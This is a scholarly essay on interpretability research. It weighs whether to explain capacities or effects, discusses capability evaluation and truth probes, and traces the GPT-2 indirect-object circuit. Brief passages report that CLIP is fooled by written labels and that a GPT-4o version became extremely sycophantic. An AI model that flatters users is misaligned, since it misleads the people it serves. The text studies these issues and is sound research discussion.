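People generalise from samples by making assumptions. Suppose the four-input system's answer depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. That number can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 such functions, and five tests, one for each number, are enough to determine the answer in all 16 cases. But behaviour gives this assumption only limited support. Even if observations of ten different cases all agree with it, 64 functions still fit them, and at most eight of those functions satisfy the assumption.

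Looking inside the system can support the assumption in a way that testing more inputs can't. If researchers find that the system adds up its inputs and that everything after this stage receives only the total, then the answer can depend only on that total. A mechanism discovered on a few inputs can thus be evidence about many others. In a real network, researchers would have to rule out other paths that carry information about the individual inputs, and they would need reason to think that the same parts work the same way on untested inputs.

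### When a network has a capacity

Networks rarely compute a function like multiplication perfectly, so researchers need a standard for deciding whether a network has the capacity. One option is a threshold for reliable success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's probability of solving it is at least some value δ, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. But a model that has memorised the answer to 23 × 14 would pass for that problem even if it could not multiply.

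The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also try to exclude such cases. On their account, a model has a capacity if there are some background conditions in which, across a range of test questions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the way software splits text into tokens, and the method for choosing output tokens from probabilities. They define trying without assuming that models have intentions. A model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

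They also propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24. The instruction then explains the output better than trying to add does, and it is a coincidence that 57 is also the correct sum.

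Such coincidences also happen outside toy examples. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Its success largely depended on simple cues, such as whether the sentences shared many words, and it did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that these cues would lead to the wrong answer. Similarly, the rule of picking the name that occurs once gives the wrong answer for the sentence about thirsty Mary.

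To evaluate a capacity on this account, researchers discard the outputs on which the model wasn't trying and score the rest. If a model gets 57 of 100 multiplication problems right, gets 3 wrong, and responds to the other 40 with remarks about mathematics, its raw score is 57%, but it succeeds on 95% of the 60 problems it tries. The higher figure is a fair measure of the capacity if the remarks result from an awkward prompt, but it is misleading if the 40 problems are those with the largest numbers, because it then leaves out the problems on which the model's method stops working. Harding and Sharadin ask researchers to decide in advance how to test whether a model is trying, and to be wary of ascribing a capacity to a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

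*Stable Behaviours or General Capacities* accepts that no behavioural test can distinguish two capacities that lead to the same outputs in all conditions. Deciding what best explains an output may therefore require intervening on the model's internal representations. On this account, mechanistic research can help establish that a network has a capacity, as well as how the capacity works.

### What failures show

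Harding and Sharadin's allowance for background conditions reflects Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction in linguistics between *competence*, the underlying capacity, and *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Someone who can multiply may make a mistake when tired. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model, not further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the format a test requires. It may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to possible continuations.

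Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated how much such obstacles matter. They borrowed the idea of *task demands* from research on children, where it means challenges in a task that are unrelated to the capacity of interest, such as understanding the question. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each:

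| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Produce the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Solving trick word problems | Produce the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct answer and a tempting wrong one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer an explicit question about the next word | Read off the word's probability |
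| Distinguishing grammatical sentences | Answer an explicit question about two sentences | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Models generally did worse with the more demanding method, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for every ability except solving trick problems, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). When Hu and Frank followed one model through training on digit patterns and word prediction, the less demanding methods gave better results earlier. A researcher who used only the demanding methods could thus overestimate how long a model must train, or how large it must be, before it has a capacity.

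Less demanding methods can also make a model look more capable than it is. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. Under the less demanding method, a model succeeded if it assigned a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. The small models did so by a slight margin, but they assigned much higher probabilities to other answers.

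Suppose a model gives a probability of 4% to $1.50, 3% to $3 and 93% to everything else. It passes the comparison but would rarely produce the right answer. It may have a weak capacity that the demanding method misses, or it may slightly favour "$1.50" for an unrelated reason. Changing the prices would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that can solve the problem should then favour the new correct answer.

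Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two ways of underestimating models. *Auxiliary oversight* means overlooking factors that impede a competent model's performance, as in Hu and Frank's examples. *Mechanistic chauvinism* means denying that a model is competent because it uses a different strategy from humans. The two multiplying machines show why this is a mistake. A network could multiply by a method that no person has ever used, and the method would be as good as the school one if it gave the right answers over the same range. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about detecting forged vases. A rule of thumb amounts to an ability to detect forgeries if it is right about every vase, not just those in the test.

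*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a tendency to demand near-perfect grammar from models while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. It suggests that some of a model's mistakes could come from interference between competing circuits. Interpretability researchers can test this by ablating the competing circuit. If the model then answers correctly, the rest of the network was already able to produce the answer. If it still fails, the experiment provides no evidence of a hidden competence.

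### Whether the names fit the network

Most of the names researchers use for capacities, such as "memory" and "reasoning", come from descriptions of people. The set of capacities that a science of the mind recognises is its *cognitive ontology*, and a long-standing worry is that these categories do not match how the brain is organised. The same could be true of a network. In a language model, what people call reasoning might be several unrelated processes, or one process might contribute to memory, reasoning and grammar.

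In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) report that parts of the brain rarely correspond one-to-one with the steps in a functional description. They recommend revising both the description and the way the brain is divided into parts until the two match. For example, theories of speech recognition had long included a step that divides the sound into segments. Neuroscientists made progress in finding this step in the brain when they shifted their focus from the connections between neurons to the rhythmic activity of groups of neurons.

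Vilas and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which researchers located components of a language model that carried factual information. Intervening on those components was not an effective way to edit the facts. They suggest that one possible reason is that the researchers had misdescribed what the components do. "Storing a fact" naturally describes something a person does, but perhaps no component of the network does just this.

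Some researchers start with a list of capacities and measure each system against it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), for example, describes AI systems by their estimated levels on eight dimensions. To check the method, the researchers simulated artificial agents with known levels and tested how accurately they could recover them. In some simulations, strength on one dimension could freely make up for weakness on another. In others, the weakest dimension limited performance to varying degrees. Such a limit is natural if every step of a functional analysis is necessary, since a system that can't carry digits will get most long multiplications wrong even if it gets every single-digit product right. These simulations can show that the method would measure the eight dimensions correctly if systems had them, but not that real systems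 divide up in this way.

*Factor analysis* is a way of looking for the divisions in the scores themselves. Researchers take the scores of many systems on many tests and look for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that would account for the correlations between tests. If models that are good at addition are usually good at multiplication too, but not especially good at grammar, this suggests one factor for arithmetic and another for grammar.

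The difficulty is that factors describe how systems differ from one another, which may have little to do with how any one of them works. In this invented example, the last two rows show the large model after researchers have ablated a component:

| System | Addition | Multiplication | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Medium model | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Large model | 80% | 60% | 90% |
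| Large model without component A | 30% | 58% | 90% |
| Large model without component B | 78% | 15% | 89% |

Across the three intact models, all the scores rise together, and a single factor accounts for every difference. This factor may not be a general ability, since the pattern could arise simply because the larger models had more training on everything. The ablations show that addition depends heavily on component A and multiplication on component B, a division that can't be seen from the single factor. They are also relevant to the functional analysis, because the school method of multiplying includes addition as a step, yet this model multiplies almost as well without component A. Either it multiplies in some other way, or another component does the adding when it multiplies.

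## The arguments for each target

Psychologists debated whether to explain capacities or effects long before interpretability researchers faced the same choice. Cummins complained in 2000 that much work in experimental psychology goes into "discovering and confirming effects" and so doesn't directly explain anything. Van Rooij and Baggio illustrate the complaint with the Stroop effect. People take longer to name the colour of green ink that spells the word "red" than to name the colour of a green patch, and calling this delay the Stroop effect doesn't explain it.

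### The case for capacities

Van Rooij and Baggio's argument for making capacities the main target runs roughly as follows:

1. An effect is something to explain, so a collection of effects explains nothing by itself.
2. Many laboratory effects are by-products of how a system exercises a capacity, like the timing of the machine that multiplies by repeated addition.
3. Capacities such as language, vision and reasoning are what define the field, and people knew about them before anyone ran an experiment.
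4. There are endlessly many possible effects, and researchers can't tell which are informative until they have theories of a capacity that predict different ones.
5. Researchers should therefore start with theories of capacities, and use effects to choose between them.

They support the fourth premise by comparing theorists who begin by collecting effects to someone who tries to write a novel by collecting sentences from random strings of letters.

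Starting with theory doesn't leave researchers free to propose anything they like, because they can test some theories before running an experiment. For example, suppose an animal leaves home, visits several feeding sites and returns. A theorist might propose that it can always find an order of visits for which

total food at the sites ≥ total cost of the round trip,

if there is one. The animal visits every site, so the total food is the same in any order, and the problem is to find a cheap enough trip. Five sites allow 5! = 120 orders. Twenty sites allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking a billion of them per second would take 77 years. There are cleverer methods than checking every order, but van Rooij and Baggio point out that this is the travelling-salesperson problem, for which the time required grows exponentially with the number of sites. The animal can't have the capacity as stated.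 The theorist could limit it to five sites, or to sites with so much food that any order pays. Each revision predicts where the animal should start to fail, and an experiment can test that prediction.

Vilas and colleagues recommend a similar approach to networks. Their running example is factual recall, which they define using triples of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The input is a triple with the attribute missing, and the output is the completed triple. Researchers can then ask whether a transformer is able to compute this function at all, and by what steps. One candidate procedure raises the scores of words associated with the subject, does the same for the relation, combines the scores and picks the highest. A simplified version, with invented numbers, looks like this:

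| Candidate | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| French | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| London | 0 | 4 | 4 |

"Paris" wins although it doesn't have the highest score in either of the first two columns. Given the procedure, researchers can look for the parts of the network that supply each column. The procedure also predicts that if they ablate the parts that supply the "capital" scores, the network will answer "French".

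### Do researchers know the capacities in advance?

The third premise is much weaker for networks than for people. Van Rooij and Baggio say that we already know that humans can learn languages and interpret complex scenes, just as people knew that apples fall before Newton explained why. Nobody has this prior knowledge about a new language model, and researchers often dispute whether it has a given capacity. Vilas and colleagues themselves point out that a model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects may have an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happened to accompany animals in its training data. They add that researchers regularly credit models with interesting capacities that more rigorous experiments then show they lack.

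Van Rooij and Baggio allow that a system can have a capacity imperfectly, provided its outputs show the relevant property more often than chance would produce. This criterion doesn't help much with the Mary-and-John sentence, because a network that picks the name that occurs once will do far better than chance on most test sets. Such a network doesn't keep track of who did what, so a detailed theory of how it does that would describe a process that doesn't occur.

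The fourth premise is more plausible. The sentence about thirsty Mary is informative because two theories predict different answers to it. A researcher who had never wondered whether the network follows events would have had little reason to write that sentence.

### Safety and the whole system

Another argument for a broad target is practical. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise a "divide-and-conquer strategy" in which researchers choose a separate tool for each question about a model. One tool might show which parts of a loan application most influenced a decision, and another how the applicant would have to change the application to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook think these tools are useful but don't show how the model as a whole turns inputs into outputs, so the tools don't help anyone predict what it will do in a new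 setting. Testing every possible input is usually infeasible, so they conclude that where failures are dangerous, researchers need to know how the system's parts work together to produce its behaviour.

One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. In 2021 researchers reported that CLIP could misclassify an object with a written label stuck on it, for example classifying an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, and a tool that highlighted the label as important would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. The researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. If the same neurons respond to a phone and to the word "phone", that would explain how a label could fool the model. Kästner and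 Crook ask readers to consider an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

The CLIP case is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal or explain weaknesses that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that safety requires knowledge of the whole system, because the researchers explained the failure with one fact about some of CLIP's neurons.

Kästner and Crook's most detailed example covers only how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. Chris Olah and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit with about 50,000 parameters in five early layers. They tested the neurons on artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled, to check that the neurons weren't just detecting particular curved objects. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by hand-setting weights to follow the same steps, and it responded to images very similarly to the original.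 This is unusually strong evidence about how the network detects curves, but it does little to explain how the network tells a wolf from a husky.

Kästner and Crook see such findings as parts of a larger explanation, so their argument depends on researchers being able to combine them. They have good reason to want more than a few separate findings, because someone who has to vouch for an airport scanner doesn't know in advance which narrow weakness a passenger will exploit.

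### The case for phenomena

Theories of capacities can also go wrong because too few facts constrain them. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, which is about social psychology, quotes Paul Meehl's complaint that theories in "soft psychology" "come and go, more as a function of baffled boredom than anything else". Eronen and Bringmann argued in 2021 that theories in psychology are weak partly because psychologists have had too few robust phenomena to build them on. A poor theory can survive for a long time if there is little it must get right.

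*Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* makes a related argument that psychologists should begin with observable patterns and work towards the mechanisms behind them. But it also criticises the common practice of explaining average effects in a population as though differences between people were equivalent to changes within one person. So reproducibility in other laboratories would not be enough to make an effect a suitable target. A very reliable average effect can still misdescribe most of the individuals who contribute to it, as the average accuracy of 95% misdescribed all ten templates.

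Meehl's complaint doesn't clearly favour either target, because the critics discussed in *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* also blamed weak theories on too much attention to statistics and methods and too little to the theoretical questions. That is close to van Rooij and Baggio's diagnosis.

For networks, there is a more specific argument for phenomena, which concerns what an experiment can test. An ablation or a patch changes a particular measure on particular inputs. Suppose researchers ablate an attention head, and accuracy falls by 45 percentage points on sentences with repeated names and by 1 point on sentences with pronouns. How much has this damaged the network's capacity to keep track of who did what? It depends on the mix of sentences:

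| Sentences with repeated names | Sentences with pronouns | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 40.6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 23.0 points |
| 10% | 90% | 5.4 points |

A specification of the capacity determines the right answer to each story, but not how common each kind of story should be. Researchers who claim only that the head matters to "tracking who did what" could therefore cite the first row and play down the third. If they had specified beforehand that the phenomenon was completing sentences with repeated names, the result would be a fall of 45 points, and they would have no choice about which stories to emphasise.

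This is a strong argument against vague targets, but a target can be both fixed and broad. Researchers studying multiplication could commit to all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and those studying stories could list ten types in advance and report the result for each. Vilas and colleagues suggest checking how likely a study's method would be to reveal that the proposed mechanism was absent if it were. A theory of a capacity can pass this check if it makes definite predictions for each type of input. As the range of inputs grows, however, the theory takes more work to test, and the network is more likely to use different mechanisms for different parts of the range.

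Van Rooij and Baggio's fourth premise is also a problem for anyone who wants to begin with phenomena. A language model has many reliable quirks, and a researcher could document dozens in a week, but their reliability doesn't show which of them deserve months of work.

### Effects as evidence

Feest questions whether researchers are mainly trying to explain things. She distinguishes phenomena from *objects of research*, which are broad subjects such as memory or attention. These objects are "epistemically blurry", meaning that researchers don't yet know where their boundaries are or what belongs inside them. An object of research may consist of several phenomena, and researchers use experimental effects mostly as evidence about what the object is like.

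Feest's example is working memory, which holds information for a short time. In 1956 George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. In 2000 Nelson Cowan argued that it was four, plus or minus one. Counting the items people recalled couldn't settle this, because people group items into chunks. Someone who repeats 661-8-400 correctly has remembered seven digits but perhaps only three chunks. Cowan tried to control for grouping, but critics questioned his definition of a chunk and whether he could know that he had prevented grouping. Feest sees this as a disagreement about how to describe working memory. The chunking effect matters as evidence in that disagreement, whether or not anyone has explained the effect.

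She also thinks philosophers of mechanism have been unclear about their targets. Craver and Darden call spatial memory the phenomenon in one of their main cases, but they also use "phenomenon" for narrower things, such as acquiring and retrieving spatial memories. Researchers who say they have explained "name completion" or "factual recall" in a network can easily cause the same confusion.

On Feest's account, a study of the Mary-and-John sentence could be valuable even to someone with no interest in the sentence itself. If the network picks the name that occurs once, this counts against the idea that it follows events, and researchers may have to revise what they count as "tracking who did what". As in the research on chunking, they have to assume provisionally that the effect is relevant to the object of research. Feest also accepts that this object may turn out not to exist as a unified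 thing, in which case researchers will probably stop using the term.

### Sketches and working models

Another way to reconcile the two targets is to treat theories of capacities as unfinished descriptions of mechanisms. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Piccinini and Craver argue that a functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones, is a *mechanism sketch*. It leaves out some of the structure, and becomes a full mechanistic explanation when researchers fill this in. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology is not independent of neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

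If they are right, the school-method analysis of multiplication is already the beginning of a mechanistic explanation of a network that multiplies. The analysis would be wrong about that network if circuit researchers found that no organised set of components carried out the method's shifting step.

Weiskopf disagrees. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, he proposes applying Craver's standards for mechanistic explanations to explanatory models in general. He argues that Cummins's functional analyses can meet these standards without being mechanistic, and can be good explanations as they are. In *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models*, he challenges Piccinini and Craver more directly. He doubts that psychological and neuroscientific models can always fit neatly into one another, because they come from different theoretical frameworks, use different basic concepts and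 account for different experimental results.

*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may depend on what a task is. If what makes something a particular task doesn't depend on any mechanism, analysing the task is different from describing a mechanism. Multiplication seems to be such a task. 23 × 14 is 322, and adding the partial products 92 and 230 is a correct way to calculate it, whatever any network does. But these facts don't show whether a given network uses that method. Weiskopf could therefore be right that the analysis explains how multiplication is possible, while Piccinini and Craver are right that a claim about how a given network multiplies has to fit what its parts do.

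Budding and Zednik (2024) focus more on what an explanation allows people to do. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, they say that "top-down" methods for explaining AI can predict a system's behaviour but rarely support targeted changes inside it, while "bottom-up" methods may support such changes but rarely predict behaviour in general. They recommend following cognitive science by building cognitive models, which reproduce behaviour and support interventions. They think some work in mechanistic interpretability already does this.

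For the multiplying network, a cognitive model based on the school method would have to produce 322 for 23 × 14 and predict what happens when researchers disable a step. If they disable the shift, for example, the network should add 92 and 23 and answer 115. If it still answers 322, or produces nonsense, something is wrong with the model or with the attempt to find the step. Passing both kinds of test over many pairs of numbers would be good evidence about the capacity, even if nobody could say what every neuron does.

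### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscientists had become so absorbed in new ways of recording and manipulating neural circuits that they were neglecting behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply this argument to language models and retell one of its examples. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists, or that feathers would be useful for it. A researcher has to see birds fly, and notice that they flap their wings, before it makes sense to ask what the feathers contribute.

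The second example comes from weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to locate objects in the dark. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals across the whole fish. Scientists later observed the fish catching prey and realised that such wide signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. The original choice of inputs had limited which mechanism researchers could find, and observing natural behaviour helped them choose better inputs. A set of template sentences could limit a circuit study in the same way.

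Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the common contrast between studying a model's behaviour and studying its mechanisms, because researchers have to study behaviour to find out what needs explaining and then to constrain their hypotheses. Beyond benchmark scores, they recommend looking systematically at unexpected behaviour in edge cases, at how performance breaks down, and at behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, such as an answer of 115 to 23 × 14.

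Friedman and Duede think that researchers can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models, such as when to trust them, by observing what the models do in a wide range of conversations and settings. They don't reject mechanistic work, but they doubt that it will contribute the most to understanding these models.

### A probe that failed on negation

Friedman and Duede's main example is the search for beliefs inside language models. Researchers give a model true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They then train a probe to tell the two apart using only the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the model represents truth, which is one requirement for having beliefs. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported a successful probe trained on affirmative statements. Levinstein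 and Herrmann showed that it did not generalize to negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general.

Later work suggests how this could happen. According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues found two directions in models' activity that are related to truth. One separates true from false statements generally, and the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. These invented numbers show the consequence for a probe that adds the two together and treats a positive sum as "true":

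| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| China is smaller than the Vatican | No | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| China is not smaller than the Vatican | Yes | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican | No | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A probe that used only the general direction would classify all four correctly. Someone who tested only affirmative statements would find the same accuracy for both probes, and might well prefer the first because its sums are farther from zero.

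The episode supports Friedman and Duede's demand for more varied tests, but it doesn't show that researchers should study models' internals less. Researchers found the failure by testing the probe on new inputs, then made progress by studying the model's activity on a wider range of statements. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later work, including a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, suggests that researchers can overcome many of the early problems.

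Friedman and Duede also raise objections that better labels for truth would not remove. A probe might detect whether experts widely believe a statement rather than whether it is true, since most of the true statements in a test set will also be widely believed. And a model that represents statements as true may still not believe them. Philosophers distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. What a person accepts changes with the practical stakes, whereas what they believe should respond to evidence. To tell whether a model believes or merely accepts a statement, researchers would need to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse for this. But researchers could run a probe while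 varying the stakes, and Friedman and Duede describe designing a suitable dataset as a research task rather than an impossibility.

To show how much one can learn without probes, they cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue, read about it or done research, the researchers repeated the questions. Both the stated views and the choices shifted significantly. Anyone deciding how long to let a model work on a task can use this result without knowing whether models really believe anything.

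Friedman and Duede admit that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and call the slow progress that results "a feature not a bug". They are right that it encourages caution, but it leaves open what a system will do in situations nobody has tested, which is the question that led Kästner and Crook to look for mechanisms.

### Whether such systems can be explained at all

The arguments so far assume that mechanistic explanations of large networks are possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain what people do by adding up the contributions of neurons. Large networks are also complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected components, so Hendrycks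 and Hiscott think researchers should study them from the top down.

They also think it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. That would be a reduction by a factor of at least a billion. If it were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far simpler. And an explanation that keeps only the main patterns will leave out rare cases, where the risks often are.

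This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes for a short explanation of a whole model, but less so for a single capacity, because a short rule can cover a very large range of inputs. One line can define multiplication for every pair of numbers, for example. A short description can sometimes cover a mechanism too. Olah and colleagues needed only a few sentences to summarise what the 50,000 parameters of their curve circuit do. Kästner and Crook add that researchers don't have to examine the 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3 one at a time, since the same patterns may recur in many places.

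Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence from past research is more troubling for narrow targets. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind identified components of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to be involved in a specific task. This took months of intensive work, and when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task, the components accounted for less of the model's performance. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading method for finding features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

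Hendrycks and Hiscott favour an alternative, *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for meaningful patterns across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them to change how a model behaves. Kästner and Crook count this as a form of mechanistic interpretability, since they define the field by its coordinated search for how a system is organised and don't require researchers to start from neurons. Williams and colleagues similarly reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, with no level more real than the others, so looking for them isn't reductionist. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, but it is also about whether finding a pattern that controls a behaviour is enough, or whether researchers also need to know how the network's parts produce and use that pattern.

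Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to several doubts of this kind. He notes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He answers the objection that the research has no practical benefits with a list of improvements, including better network designs that came out of work on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. He thinks that if current methods can't deliver explanations, researchers should look for better ones. That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to abandon the field, but it includes no estimate of how much the field's methods will be able to explain.

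Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story on safety to point to, and that the gains so far seemed to have come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and good software design. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. People detected the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible for it.

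Potts also says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as models enter situations with higher stakes and more determined adversaries.

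## A circuit for one narrow behaviour, and how far it holds

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Later studies have tested the circuit it describes in many ways, so it is a good case for judging how far a finding about a narrow behaviour extends.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour *indirect object identification*, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Each sentence names the giver twice and the recipient once, and either person can come first. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the recipient's name minus that of the giver's. Over 100,000 sentences this averaged 3.56, and the recipient's name had the higher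 logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the recipient's name about 35 times as probable as the giver's. But the recipient's name had an average probability of only 49%, so much of the probability went to other words, which the logit difference doesn't include.

Wang and colleagues propose that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
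2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

This is the rule of picking the name that occurs once, and it gives the right answer on all 15 templates.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit has 26 heads of seven types. A head *attends to* a position when it gives that position a large weight. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the types work as follows:

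| Type | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | where this word occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | that the preceding word was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | where "John" occurred before, and that it is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
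| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The network detects the repetition at the second "John" by two routes. Duplicate token heads find the first "John" directly. In the other route, a previous token head leaves information about "John" at "went", which an induction head at the second "John" then uses to find "went". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated pattern, but this circuit uses their output as a marker of repetition.

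The next stage happens at "to". An attention head computes its weights by comparing a *query* vector at its own position with a *key* vector at each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the giver) bring the marker from the second "John" to the "to" position, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then give less weight to both occurrences of "John" and more to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to. The negative name movers partly undo this by lowering that name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

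They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with a method they call *path patching*. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along the route from that head to a chosen target, holding the other heads on that route fixed. They first targeted the logits, which led them to the name movers, then the name movers' queries, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and so on.

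They also checked that name movers copy names by calculating what each one would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the S-inhibition heads write, they patched in outputs from altered sentences, which let them separately change the information about which name to avoid and which position to avoid.

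| | Position intact | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the network give the giver's name the higher logit, while reversing the name signal alone only halves the logit difference. So the name movers rely mainly on position to avoid the giver. According to Wang and colleagues, the two signals account for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two people, and neither signal is about giving.

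The account has a large gap because it covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. When they removed every MLP after the first layer from the full network, it favoured the giver, with a logit difference of −1.1. The behaviour evidently depends on something the MLPs do that the circuit does not include.

### Three tests of a circuit

To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences from the same template. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name. If F(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit C intact, and F(M) is the average for the full model M, the first test, faithfulness, is

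|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46.

The circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. But a "naive" circuit half its size, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, had comparable faithfulness, so this score could not distinguish them.

The second test, *completeness*, is meant to catch missing parts. Suppose a network has two separate circuits that can each do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. The omission shows up when the researcher removes that circuit from the network and the network still succeeds. So for every set K of heads in the circuit,

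|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means "without K". There are 2²⁶ sets of 26 heads, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The differences were small when they removed random sets or whole types of head. But when they built up sets one head at a time, looking for the worst case, the difference reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and nobody could say what they had in common.

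*Minimality* tests for unnecessary parts. Each head v should make a difference once some other set K is gone:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

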